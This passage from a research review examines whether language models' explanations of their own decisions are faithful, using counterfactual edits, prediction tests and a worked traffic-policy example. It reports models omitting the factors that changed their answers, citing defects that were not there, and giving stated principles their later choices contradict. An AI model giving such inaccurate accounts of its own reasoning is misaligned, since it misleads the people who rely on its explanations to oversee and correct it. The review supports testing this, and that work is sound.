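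The models answered factual questions by choosing among four or six candidates, each with a short profile. In one case, the question was which of two films had the director who died later. Llama-3.1-8B chose *Nootrukku Nooru*. When Rastogi asked which option it had ruled out, it named *The Hole in the Wall* and gave as its reason that the profile did not mention the director's death. Rastogi then added a sentence to that profile saying that the director had died in 2010. The sentence came from another film's profile and was false for this one, but the model's only stated objection was that the information was missing. When Rastogi asked the question again, the model switched to *The Hole in the Wall* and gave the new sentence as its reason.

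Any extra text might have had this effect, so Rastogi also tried an irrelevant sentence of about the same length, which in this case was about a season of Chilean football. The model kept its original choice. Rastogi repeated the comparison in three runs and counted the cases where only one of the two sentences made the model switch to the rejected option:

| Run | Only the missing fact worked | Only the irrelevant sentence worked | Odds ratio |
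|---|---|---|---|
| Three models, four options | 25 | 7 | 3.57 |
| Three other models, four options | 10 | 6 | 1.67 |
| The original three models, six options | 32 | 15 | 2.13 |

The *odds ratio* here is the number in the first column of counts divided by the number in the second, so 25 ÷ 7 = 3.57. A ratio of 1 would mean the missing fact worked no better than the irrelevant sentence. In the run that produced 3.57, the plausible range was 1.54 to 8.26, and the result held up after Rastogi corrected for making twelve comparisons. It did not hold up in either of the other runs, though both ratios were above 1. The run with new models had too few cases to tell a weaker effect from none.

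Even in the successful run, the missing fact produced only 18 more switches than the irrelevant sentence in about 380 cases, or just under 5%. Rastogi also found that the placement of the text could matter as much as its content. In 36 cases from the run with six options, the only change that made the model switch was adding the irrelevant sentence to the option it had named, compared with 9 cases for adding the sentence to an option it had not mentioned. The named option was probably the runner-up, so a small change could move it into first place.

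Some of the switches may also be correct answers to the altered question. When the question is which film's director died later, a new date of death can make a different film the right answer. Rastogi could not rule out this explanation for most of the questions about directors.

In about 32% of the rejections that named a specific defect, the profile did not have that defect. For example, the explanation might cite a missing date when the date was in the profile. These explanations are false but not necessarily unfaithful, because a model that misread a profile could have rejected the option for exactly the stated reason. Rastogi left these cases out of the main test because there was nothing to add.

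The six models were small (3 to 14 billion parameters), and all three in the second run were Qwen models or built on them. Larger models may make fewer false complaints, and the reasons they give may matter more.

The test can also reject a faithful reason. In the traffic example, Process 1 dropped parking fees because public support was 4 and the cut-off was 5. If support rose to 5, parking fees would pass the cut-off but score only 6.1, and bus lanes would still win with 6.7. The city's reason for dropping parking fees was true, but fixing the problem would not have changed the outcome. The same fix would have changed the outcome for the congestion charge. A better test would check whether the option gets back onto the shortlist, as well as whether it wins.

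### Do explanations help an observer predict the model?

The studies so far looked for omissions and for reasons that made no difference. An explanation with these faults may still give people useful information about how a model decides. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured how much, on the view that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. For example, if a model diagnoses heart disease and gives the patient's age as the reason, an observer might expect a different answer for a much younger patient.

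The test works like this:

1. A model answers a question about a case and explains its answer.
2. The researchers take a similar case from the same collection of records. It usually differs in one or two details.
3. Another model, the *predictor*, reads the original case and answer, then predicts how the first model will answer the new case.
4. The predictor makes the prediction again with the explanation in front of it.
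5. The researchers compare both predictions with what the first model actually answers.

They call the result *normalized simulatability gain*:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

The fraction's denominator is the largest possible improvement, which is 100% minus the accuracy without explanations. For Qwen 3 32B, explanations raised the predictors' accuracy from 71.18% to 81.44%. The gain is 10.26 ÷ 28.82, or about 36%, which means that wrong predictions fell by about a third. This is a net figure, because an explanation can also turn a right prediction into a wrong one.

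Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of cases. The topics ranged from diabetes and income to moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit. Five models acted as predictors. Explanations helped for all 18 models tested, with gains from 11% to 37%.

This is a good reply to the claim that models' explanations are worthless. The test also suits newer models, because planted hints rarely change their answers. In an online summary of the work, Mayne, Kang and colleagues note that Anthropic stopped using a hint test with Claude Sonnet 4.5 for that reason.

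#### Would any sensible explanation do?

An explanation could help a predictor without describing how the model decided. Without explanations, the predictors too often expected the model's answer to change. One of them, gpt-oss-20b, wrongly predicted a change in 35% of the cases where the answer stayed the same. With explanations, this fell to 18%. Perhaps any confident argument for the original answer would have had some of this effect.

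To find out, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one that a model from another family had written for the same answer. Nisbett and Wilson made a similar comparison with observers.

| Model family | Gain with its own explanations | Gain with another family's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
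| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every family, models' own explanations were better than those written by a different model, so they contained something the other explanations lacked. But roughly nine-tenths of the benefit remained when a different model wrote the explanation. Another model's explanation could also be accurate, because models may often decide for similar reasons. Even so, most of the 36% gain is not evidence of self-knowledge.

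The small advantage that remains could come from a model reading its own chain of thought before explaining itself. This can't fully explain the advantage, because the Gemma 3 models had one too and wrote no separate reasoning. According to the online summary, models may simply have learned facts about themselves in training. The same doubt applies to models' reports of their criterion weights.

#### Where the explanations misled

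Explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer in about 15% of cases for the smallest model and between 6% and 9% for the leading ones. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to either continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It continued straight, explaining that with equal numbers it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved into the men. Anyone who believed the stated principle would have expected it to continue straight again.

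This was not typical, though it resembles the omissions in hiring. When models predicted people's incomes, their explanations were more likely to mislead if the new case differed in education or occupation, but not if it differed in race, sex or age. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly had trouble describing how they used the main factors, and were not covering up sensitive ones.

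Randomness explains only part of the remaining error. A model sometimes gives different answers to the same question, so no explanation could make it perfectly predictable. But a predictor that knew Qwen 3 32B's most common answer to each question would have had a gain of 78%, more than twice the 36% gain from the model's explanations.

The average gain varied widely by topic, from 43% for diabetes to only 6% for moral dilemmas. On the dilemmas, some models' explanations made predictions worse, and Gemma 3 12B had a gain of −30%. The low average is a concern for policy choices, which also involve trade-offs between values such as fairness and speed. However, the pairs of dilemmas were built differently from the other pairs, and the topics differ in many ways, so it isn't clear that moral judgement caused the low gain.

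Gains also fell as the new case became less like the original. This matters for policy because people often want to know how a model would handle a quite different set of options. Knowing about the cut-off in Process 1 would help a resident predict the effect of a change in public support, but it would help less if the city changed its budget and added ten new policies.

### Do larger models explain themselves better?

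Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, found that a model's size strongly affected how faithful its explanations were. They tested ten open models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Each model first classified a text, such as a film review as positive or negative. It then edited the text as little as possible to change its own answer, and classified the edited version without being told where it came from. Kalyvas and colleagues counted the edit as a faithful explanation if the answer changed.

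On average, each doubling in size raised the success rate by 12 percentage points. But most of the improvement came among the smaller models. With the basic prompt and film reviews, the Qwen results were:

| Parameters | Edits that changed the model's answer |
|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 17% |
| 3 billion | 22% |
| 7 billion | 65% |
| 14 billion | 81% |
| 32 billion | 92% |
| 72 billion | 94% |

Some levelling off is inevitable because the rate can't go above 100%, so the average of 12 points should not be used to predict results for much larger models.

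A model can also pass this test with little information about its own decision process. To make a negative review positive, it can replace "dull" with "engaging", and nearly any reader would classify the result as positive. A larger model is better at editing and at classifying, and either skill raises the score. Kalyvas and colleagues checked that the edited texts stayed close to the originals, but changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

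In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) used cases with only two to four numbers or categories, so they could try every combination and find exactly where a model's answer changed. In one task, the model judged whether a house was worth more than $1.5 million from its area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. It then had to change those details so that it would give the other answer.

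OpenAI's o3 succeeded every time. But when it had to turn a cheaper house into an expensive one, it often chose the largest house allowed, with 10,000 square feet and every other feature at its maximum. Such an edit reveals almost nothing about the point at which the model's answer changes. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would alter the answer, models usually changed too little. On a similar task about income, the average success rate fell from 97% to 36%. No model found the exact smallest change in more than 32% of cases on any task, and more capable models were not clearly better.

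This is close to asking a model for its cut-off. Suppose a resident asks how much public support the congestion charge would need under Process 1. The useful answer is 5, the minimum that would change the outcome. An answer of 4 would be wrong, and 10 would change the outcome but greatly exaggerate how much support is needed. These experiments suggest that models often can't give the minimum.

Larger models also did better on a test of whether explanations mention what affected the answer. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, inserted a random adjective or adverb into short texts and checked whether the model's answer changed and whether its explanation mentioned the word. In one text, an older man was sweeping the ground near a building. After they added "greyish" to describe the building, a large Qwen model went from almost certain that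 the text did not establish whether the man was outdoors to 94% sure that he was, but its explanation mentioned only the sweeping.

A model could pass a crude version of this test by repeating the whole text in every explanation. Siegel and colleagues therefore compared how often explanations mentioned words that changed the answer with how often they mentioned words that did not. They tested 75 models, and larger ones did better within each family. But the models were answering common-sense questions, and the researchers point out that an accurate model probably has no conflict there between giving its real reasons and giving convincing ones. In hiring there is a conflict, because a model would sound worse if it admitted that race influenced its decision.

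Mayne and colleagues' prediction test gives a more mixed picture:

| Model family | Gain, from smallest to largest model |
|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (0.6 to 32 billion parameters) | 11%, 16%, 24%, 29%, 34%, 36% |
| Gemma 3 (1 to 27 billion parameters) | 18%, 37%, 34%, 35% |
| GPT-5 (nano, mini, 5.2) | 33%, 34%, 35% |
| Claude 4.5 (Haiku, Sonnet, Opus) | 27%, 34%, 28% |
| Gemini 3 (Flash, Pro) | 31%, 28% |

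Very small models explained themselves poorly. Above a modest size, larger models did not explain themselves clearly better or worse, although the sizes of the GPT, Claude and Gemini models are not public.

The results differ partly because the tests require different things. A model only has to find one big enough edit to change its own answer, which it can do using general patterns in good and bad reviews. An explanation that helps a predictor has to make clear which small changes matter and which don't, and that depends more on how the particular model reaches its answers. The prediction test is therefore closer to what a resident needs from a policy explanation.

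Among the small models, explanations improved as the models did, which gives the scale view some support. The levelling off is closer to what the regime view predicts, since the largest models write very convincing explanations that are little more informative than those of medium-sized ones. But it may also have occurred because larger models decide in more complicated ways, so their explanations have more to describe, or because the predictors missed useful information. None of these studies varied the number of criteria along with model size, so they cannot show whether size helps more or less as a judgement becomes more complex.

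In the one direct comparison of long and short explanations, Mayne and colleagues gave predictors either the Qwen 3 models' chain of thought, which averaged 722 words, or the explanation written for the user, which averaged 135. Predictors did better with the short explanation, perhaps because they had trouble finding the important parts of the long one. Giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 more time to reason improved its explanations only slightly, and it made no clear difference for GPT-5.2. If better explanations are possible, they will probably require changes in how models learn to explain themselves or how they make the decision, not size or length alone.

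## How can the explanation of a policy recommendation be tested?

Most experiments on models' explanations have used exam questions, job applications or pairs of options with ready-made ratings. A model that advises a government has to read long documents and decide what matters in them. Researchers have begun to study this kind of work, but have mostly measured the models' answers, not whether the explanations are faithful.

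### What studies of policy work have measured

*When Federal Agencies Pick AI Vendors, They Are Buying Different Policy Interpretations* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026), an article on the website Tech Policy Press, describes giving ChatGPT, Claude and Grok the same checklist for analysing a US rule. The rule, since revoked, governed which countries could use the most powerful American AI systems. All three models treated it mainly as a national security policy. ChatGPT and Claude also identified its provisions on cybersecurity, compliance and audits, but Grok missed them.

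*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the article, presents a checklist of 31 items in five areas, including national security and competition. The researchers built it with 91 AI policies, most of them American, and tried it on 883 government documents. Six commercial models scored items from 0 (not addressed) to 100 (a central focus, with enforceable requirements). The prompt gave each item a weight, and each area's score was the weighted sum of its item scores, as in the traffic example.

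These are some of the scores for the European Union's Digital Markets Act, which regulates large online platforms:

| Model | Competition | Civil and human rights | Safety and security |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78.75 | 29 | 28.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.5 | 33.33 | 12.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 53.75 | 25 |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | 100 | 60.25 | 13.75 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking | 77.5 | 55 | 0 |
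| Kimi K2.5 | 83.75 | 45 | 11.25 |

All six models gave competition the highest score, but they disagreed about the other areas. Gemini and Grok both gave civil and human rights more than 50, so Carvão and colleagues overstate their finding when they conclude that the commercial models saw only the law's main category. They compared the models against a program that measures how close a policy's wording is to each checklist item. The program scored all five areas between 39 and 51, but such programs tend to produce scores in a narrow range, so the similar scores may not reflect the law itself.

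Since the prompt fixed the weights, the models should have differed only in how they rated the items. But some of Claude's scores don't fit the weights. Every weight is a multiple of 5%, so whole-number ratings should give a total that is a multiple of 0.05. Claude's national security score for a Colorado law on AI was 4.17, which is what one rating of 25 and five of 0 would give if all six items counted equally (25 ÷ 6). At least four of its other scores, including the 33.33 in the table, also don't fit the weights. Either Claude ignored the weights or the researchers compiled the results incorrectly. In both cases, an explanation that quoted the prompt's weights would misdescribe how these scores were produced.

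The study required the models to justify every score, but the researchers analysed only the scores, so it does not test whether the justifications were faithful. The models also scored only how much each policy deals with a topic and did not recommend any policy. The researchers used one standard prompt, and different wording might have changed the pattern in the scores.

An experiment on public spending is closer to a policy recommendation. In *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026) had four models divide the social budgets of Spain and Germany among twelve areas, such as health and housing. Each model did this six times for each country. For Spain, GPT-4o gave pensions an average of 7.9% and Claude 25.6%. European countries spend about 40% to 45% of their social budgets on pensions. The models also had to justify each share in a sentence or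 two, but the paper analyzes only the vocabulary of these justifications. GPT-4o used the word "billion" about 400 times for each country, while Claude and DeepSeek wrote more about "support" and "programs".

A counterfactual test would be easy to add. The prompt for Spain mentioned its ageing population, which a model might give as the reason for its pension share. Researchers could delete the mention and check whether the share fell. They would need many runs, because DeepSeek's share for health in Spain varied from 7% to 24% with the same prompt. GPT-4o and DeepSeek also each divided the two countries' budgets in almost the same way, although the prompts described different problems. If either model justified its figures by one country's particular problems, researchers would have good reason to doubt that explanation.

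Policy benchmarks have the same gap. *POLIS-Bench* (2025) tests whether models can interpret clauses, propose solutions and judge compliance in Chinese and English. It scores the answers for accuracy and similarity in meaning, so a model could do well even if its explanations were unfaithful.

*AI-Mediated Explainable Regulation for Justice* (Hofweber, Sudmann and Pournaras, 2026) says that if a language model made a regulatory decision and gave reasons, it would remain "unclear whether those reasons actually determined its decision" or only supported it afterwards. The article proposes a different kind of system and does not report an experiment.

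No published experiment seems to have tested whether a model's explanation of its recommendation about real policies describes what produced that recommendation. The closest is probably Freedman and Toni's experiment, in which models chose between two policies, each described by four ratings.

### What is the explanation for?

People who ask for an explanation may want a *justification*, which gives reasons to think the recommendation is right, or a *causal account* of how the system reached it. Only the causal account has to be faithful.

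Suppose a model recommends bus lanes because they are affordable and fair. The city council can check both claims. If they are true, they count in favour of bus lanes, even if the model picked the policy at random.

But an accurate justification can still be one-sided. The congestion charge has the highest rating for traffic reduction, parking fees have the highest for affordability, and the metro line has the most public support. A model could write a short, accurate case for any of them, so the council would have to compare all the options, not just check what the model wrote about the one it recommended.

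Predicting the model's next recommendation requires a causal account, not just a justification. If the council plans to use the model again next year, it needs to know what the model will recommend when costs or public opinion change. A causal account is also needed to find a hidden bias, because a model that favours policies for wealthy districts could give true and sensible reasons every time.

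People who want to challenge a decision may need both. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025) argue in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* that the value of contesting a decision should shape the right to an explanation when courts use AI. In the traffic example, a resident might prove that the congestion charge is much fairer than it was rated. This would be a good argument for the charge, but it would not change the result under Process 1, which removed the charge for lack of public support.

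### The reasons an agency must stand by

US courts have long had to decide what to do when a government agency gives a bad reason for a decision that might be defensible on other grounds. The main rule comes from the Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943).

The managers of a utility company had bought 12,407 of its shares while the Commission was considering plans to reorganise it. The Commission approved a plan that let other holders of such shares exchange them for stock in the new company, but gave the managers only what they had paid, plus interest. The Commission admitted that the managers had acted honestly and paid a fair price, but ruled that earlier court decisions barred such purchases.

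The Supreme Court found that the earlier decisions did no such thing. The Commission then argued that its long experience with reorganisations justified a strict rule. The Court replied that this might be a good reason, but the Commission had not based its order on it. Courts must judge an agency's order on the grounds "upon which the record discloses that its action was based". Congress had given the policy judgement to the Commission, so the Court could not make it on the Commission's behalf.

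Stack (2007), in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, points out that this is unusual. A US court can uphold a law for reasons Congress never gave, and an appeals court can uphold a lower court's judgment even if the lower court's reasons were wrong.

The *Chenery* rule commits an agency to its stated reasons, but it doesn't guarantee that those reasons produced the decision. The US Supreme Court faced this problem in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). The Secretary of Commerce had decided to ask about citizenship on the census, on the stated grounds that the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters.

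The Court found that the evidence could support his choice. But internal documents showed he had wanted the question since taking office, and that the Voting Rights Act had played little part in his decision. According to Justia's summary of the case, his staff had tried to get other agencies to request the data before turning to this reason. Courthouse News quotes the Court's conclusion that the sole stated reason "seems to have been contrived".

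The Court did not require a complete explanation. It said judges can't reject an agency's reasons just because the agency may have had other, unstated reasons. In the terms used for AI explanations, the Court was much stricter about dependence than about completeness.

Judges also rarely investigate whether officials' stated reasons were their real ones. They normally require strong evidence of bad faith first, partly because questioning officials about their motives intrudes on another branch of government. This concern applies much less to a language model, which an investigator can rerun thousands of times without questioning any official.

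The rule suggests a useful division of responsibility for a city council, even though it does not apply to one. An official who studies a model's reasons and agrees with them can adopt them as the city's own and defend them. If the official copies them without thinking, the city may publish reasons that affected neither the official's decision nor the model's recommendation.

### Should the law require an explanation?

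*Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017), which predates the current chatbots, recommended holding AI systems to about the same standard of explanation as people. Its team of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists thought this would usually be technically feasible, though sometimes burdensome.

In *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"* (2023), Babic and Cohen argue against a general duty of this kind. They distinguish *interpretable* systems, which are simple enough for people to follow, from *explainable* ones, which are too complicated to follow and are explained by a second program. The second program finds a simple formula that imitates the original system. The formula can't be a perfect copy, because then it could replace the original.

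One example is an imaginary law school that uses a complicated network to predict applicants' performance from their college grades and admission test scores. The school explains each prediction with LIME, which makes altered copies of a case and fits a formula to the network's behaviour near one applicant. Someone has to choose what counts as near, how complicated the formula may be and how to measure its errors. Mathematics doesn't settle these choices, and different choices may give different explanations. A rejected applicant might get one explanation based on grades and another based on the test score, and would not know which to improve.

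Babic and Cohen conclude that such explanations often can't help people plan, reveal the actual reasons for a decision or support judgements of blame. Where reasons matter enough, they would rather consider an interpretable system, even if it may be less accurate.

They mainly target separate programs like LIME, not language models that explain themselves. A language model's after-the-fact explanation has a similar weakness, since nothing forces it to match the process that produced the answer. But experiments can test whether it does match for a particular model and task. A law that required test results would be harder to satisfy with plausible text than one that required only an explanation.

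Such a law would also have to state how much error is acceptable. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) argues that regulators can't demand explanations that are both simpler than a fixed standard and as accurate as they like, because for some systems no such explanation exists. Process 1 does have one, since two sentences describe it exactly, but nobody knows in advance whether a language model's policy advice will.

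### A test procedure

Someone who can run the model repeatedly could test its explanation like this:

1. Give the model the same material at least 20 times, each time in a new conversation, and count how often it recommends each option.
2. Ask for its criterion weights, any cut-offs and the reason it rejected each option. Write down what these answers predict before changing anything.
3. Change one criterion for one option at a time. Include values just above and just below every stated cut-off.
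4. Improve a rejected option on the defect that the model gave as its reason. Check whether the option gets onto the shortlist as well as whether it wins. In a separate version, add an irrelevant detail of about the same length, as Rastogi did.
5. Run each version as many times as the original, and count how many of the results the explanation predicted. Do the same for a rival explanation, such as equal weights or an account written by another model.

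Writing down the predictions before seeing the results makes it harder to reinterpret a vague explanation afterwards. For example, "Bus lanes offer the best balance" seems to fit almost any result. If the model can't turn its explanation into predictions, that already shows a problem.

Twenty runs are enough to detect only large effects. If a model recommends an option about half the time, a change of less than about 30 percentage points between two sets of 20 runs could easily be chance. With 200 runs in each set, that threshold falls to about 10 points.

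Comparing the model's explanation with the rival one in the last step shows whether the model's own explanation helps predict its recommendations. If bus lanes are far ahead on every criterion, almost any explanation will predict that the model keeps recommending them.

### Testing the traffic recommendation

Suppose the city's model reports that it gave all five criteria equal weight and used no cut-off, which is Process 2. A resident suspects that it really used Process 1, which drops any policy with public support below 5. Both processes choose bus lanes from the original ratings, so the resident changes only the congestion charge's support:

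| Support for the congestion charge | Process 1 chooses | Process 2 chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (original) | Bus lanes | Bus lanes, 6.8 to 6.0 |
| 4 | Bus lanes | Bus lanes, 6.8 to 6.2 |
| 5 | Congestion charge, 7.1 to 6.7 | Bus lanes, 6.8 to 6.4 |
| 6 | Congestion charge, 7.2 to 6.7 | Bus lanes, 6.8 to 6.6 |
| 7 | Congestion charge, 7.3 to 6.7 | Tie at 6.8 |
| 8 | Congestion charge, 7.4 to 6.7 | Congestion charge, 7.0 to 6.8 |

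Raising support from 3 to 5 distinguishes the two processes. If the model then switches to the congestion charge, the prediction based on its explanation was wrong. Raising support only to 4 would have no effect under either process. Raising it to 8 would lead to the charge under both, and the resident might conclude that the explanation had passed the test.

A model with no cut-off might also switch at 5 if it had ranked the charge just behind bus lanes, since a little more support would then be enough to put the charge first. To check this, the resident can leave support at 4 and raise the charge's other four ratings to 10. The charge would then beat bus lanes in any weighted sum that gave support less than half the total weight. Process 2 would score it 8.8. If the model still recommends bus lanes, it is probably using a cut-off or something very like one.

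Another easy test is to remove the winning option and see which one replaces it. Without bus lanes, Process 1 chooses the metro line, with a score of 5.9, and Process 2 chooses parking fees, with 6.2.

Taking bus lanes off the list also helps the resident test the stated reason for rejecting parking fees, because parking fees lose to bus lanes even with enough support to pass the Process 1 cut-off. With bus lanes gone, raising support for parking fees from 4 to 5 changes Process 1's choice from the metro line to parking fees, which confirms that reason.

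An explanation that passes all these tests may still describe the wrong process. This matters little to a council that only wants to predict recommendations about similar policies, but more if its next decision involves very different policies.

### Cost and combinations

Changing each of the 30 ratings once up and once down gives 60 versions, or 1,200 runs at 20 runs each. With 600 policies and 50 criteria, the same plan would take 1.2 million runs, and each might involve reading long documents. The tester would learn nothing from most of those changes. Looking for cases where two explanations conflict, as they do when the charge's support is 5, would take far fewer runs.

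Changing one thing at a time can also miss criteria that work together. In the earlier example with three cut-offs, road widening failed on both affordability and traffic reduction. Fixing only one would still leave it off the shortlist, so a tester might wrongly conclude that neither mattered. Testing every pair of the 30 ratings, with one change per pair, would take 435 versions and 8,700 runs. A tester could start with pairs that experts expect to interact. For example, one expert interviewed by Carvão and colleagues warned that relying on several provisions might weaken the effect of any one of them.

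Another difficulty is that real policies rarely come with ratings. To raise support for the congestion charge, a tester might add that residents now back it because the money will pay for buses, but this also makes the charge seem fairer. A better test would change only a poll result and ask the model to rate the policy on every criterion before and after the change. These ratings are self-reports too, so they can reveal an obvious side effect but can't prove there are none.

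The procedure could also help decide between the scale and regime views. Researchers could repeat it with 5, 10, 20 and 40 criteria, ask for both short and long explanations, and check whether the longer ones keep predicting the results or stop helping at some point.

### Options that never reached the list

If a city simply asks a model how to reduce traffic, the model chooses which policies to consider. Its explanation might cover six policies without mentioning free buses. If asked why it left them out, the model would probably give a sensible reason, but it may never have considered free buses.

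The city can add free buses to the list and run the comparison again. If the model then recommends them, the original recommendation depended on their absence. If it doesn't, the result shows that the model would have rejected free buses, but not that it did reject them in the original comparison.

Asking the original question many times gives more information. Suppose the model lists free buses as an option in only 12 of 100 runs but recommends them in 9 of those 12. Its explanation for choosing bus lanes may accurately describe how it compared the options it listed, but the outcome of most runs depended on free buses being left off the list.

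Criteria can also be missing. Carvão and colleagues chose five of ten policy areas to keep the project manageable, leaving out copyright, labour and elections. They state this openly, but a model that picks its own criteria may not disclose what it left out. Testers can find criteria to add and test by consulting other models, published policy reviews and residents, though this won't uncover any that nobody has thought of.

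## Can faithful explanations be built in or trained?

Testing can show that an explanation is wrong, but it doesn't produce a better one. To get better explanations, developers can move the weighing out of the model and into ordinary code, or train the model to report what influenced its answers. They can also translate the network's internal numbers into text and compare the result with the explanation.

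### Letting code do the weighing

Suppose the city stops asking its model for a recommendation and does this instead:

1. Officials list the policies and criteria, and set the weights and cut-offs.
2. The model rates one policy on one criterion, in a conversation that contains nothing else. With six policies and five criteria, it does this 30 times.
3. An ordinary program drops every policy that fails a cut-off and calculates the weighted sums for the rest.
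4. The program prints the ratings, the policies that each cut-off removed and the final scores.

The printout is faithful about the filtering because the program applied the rules it prints, which is also why MYCIN's explanations were faithful. A resident could see that the cut-off for public support had eliminated the congestion charge, lower that cut-off from 5 to 3, and find that the charge would then win with 6.9. One run would be enough, because the code always gives the same result for the same ratings.

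The ratings are still judgements made inside a network. If the model gives the congestion charge 3 for public support and writes that residents dislike new fees, that reason is as doubtful as any other after-the-fact explanation. The reason matters because a rating of 5 would have changed the city's decision.

An overall impression can influence the ratings too. A model that reads an enthusiastic report on bus lanes may rate them highly even on criteria that the report barely covers. Separate conversations stop one rating from affecting the next, but they don't help if the model reads the same report every time. The city could supply only the passages relevant to each criterion, but selecting them would be another filtering step to explain.

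The printout also does not show why officials chose these six policies, these five criteria or a cut-off of 5. They might have tried several cut-offs and kept the one that gave the result they wanted, and the printout would still describe the calculation correctly.

This method makes an explanation faithful by changing how the city decides. That is fine if the city acts on the program's result, but it doesn't settle the dispute between the scale and regime views. The change may also make the city's decisions worse, which would be a legibility penalty.

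### The cost of separate steps

Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, measured this kind of cost on an early Claude model. They gave it 1,200 multiple-choice questions, such as whether the bands LostAlone and Guster had the same number of members, and compared three methods:

- *Chain of thought*: the model reasons step by step in the usual way.
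- *Subquestions together*: the model writes simpler questions and answers them, all in one conversation.
- *Subquestions apart*: the model answers each simpler question in a new conversation, without the original question, then uses the answers to choose an option.

With the last method, one conversation might ask only how many members Guster had.

| | Chain of thought | Subquestions together | Subquestions apart |
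|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Sensitivity to mistakes in the reasoning | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Change in accuracy with a misleading cue in the prompt | −11.3 points | −16.0 points | −3.6 points |

Higher figures in the two sensitivity rows mean the answer depended more on the written reasoning. Answering subquestions in separate conversations gave the highest figures. It also largely protected the model from misleading cues, such as a user's wrong suggestion, because those conversations usually didn't contain the cue. Writing subquestions in a single conversation gave no such protection.

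Answering subquestions separately lowered accuracy by 4.2 percentage points compared with an ordinary chain of thought. The model was still more accurate than when it answered directly after seeing worked examples, which gave 79.7%. But on elementary science questions, it was right 88.0% of the time when it answered directly and 85.7% when it used separate subquestions. Splitting up a question that needs only one fact may remove useful context without any benefit.

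The model had access to the original question when it wrote the subquestions and when it combined the answers, so a misleading cue could still affect both steps. The city's procedure avoids this because officials write the questions and code combines the ratings.

All these questions had right answers, so we can't infer from the experiment how much separate steps would worsen a policy choice, and the model is several generations old. VERDICT, a more recent system mentioned in *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to judging by many criteria. It matches patients to clinical trials and uses a layer of formal logic to show what its decisions depend on. A trial can have many entry conditions, but a patient normally has to meet all of them, so the task mostly involves checking cut-offs, with little weighing of one criterion against another.

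### Training a model to name what influenced it

Zhou and colleagues let the model make the decision internally and trained it to report on that decision. They gave models factual questions along with a piece of outside information, such as a user's remark that the answer might be X. The model had to answer, then add a line naming any information its answer depended on, or write "none".

To find out whether the information had mattered, the researchers asked the question four more times without it. They counted the information as influential if the model had originally given the suggested answer but gave it in no more than one of the four reruns. They counted it as not influential if the model had originally rejected the suggestion, or if it gave the suggested answer in at least three reruns. They left out the unclear cases.

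A model can make two kinds of error on this task. An *omission* leaves out information that changed the answer. A *false attribution* names information that made no difference, which can mislead people just as badly. If a model would have answered X anyway, it has independently confirmed the user's guess, but a user who reads that it relied on the guess will discount the answer. The researchers combined the two error rates into one score:

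balanced accuracy = 1 − (omission rate + false-attribution rate) ÷ 2

A model that always writes "none" makes no false attributions but omits everything, so it scores 0.50, the same as random guessing.

Eleven leading commercial models scored between 0.50 and 0.66. Claude Opus 5.5 mentioned the user's suggestion in only 10% of the cases where it had made a difference. GPT-5 mini mentioned it in 71% of such cases, but also in 65% of the cases where it had made no difference.

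The researchers then trained four open models on their own responses. They kept each model's reasoning and answer, and replaced only the last line with one that matched the reruns. No person had to label anything. These are the results for users' suggestions:

| Model | Omissions before | Omissions after | False attributions before | False attributions after | Balanced accuracy before | Balanced accuracy after |
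|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 14% | 1% | 14% | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 6% | 21% | 14% | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 7B version | 66% | 7% | 14% | 20% | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 8B version | 56% | 19% | 19% | 12% | 0.62 | 0.85 |

These scores are less impressive than they look, because a simple rule that names the suggestion whenever the answer agrees with it would score between 0.76 and 0.89. The rule works because a model rarely gives a particular wrong answer unless someone suggests it. A harder test uses only answers that agree with the suggestion, where the rule does no better than chance. On this test, three of the models improved from scores of 0.49–0.68 to 0.74–0.82. So they had learned something about whether they needed the suggestion, though the researchers don't claim that the models can observe their own processing.

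The results also depended on which part of the model's output the researchers trained. When they taught Qwen3-8B to acknowledge suggestions in its reasoning, it scored 0.74 there but only 0.50 in its final answer, so a city that sees only that answer would have gained nothing.

### Does the training carry over?

The training covered users' suggestions, retrieved passages, the output of tools such as web search, and answers from another AI. Zhou and colleagues then tried kinds of information that the models had not trained on. For Qwen3-8B, balanced accuracy changed like this:

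| Source of the suggested answer | Included in training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool output | Yes | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Another AI's answer | Yes | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| Question metadata | No | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| User who claims expertise | No | 0.68 | 0.79 |
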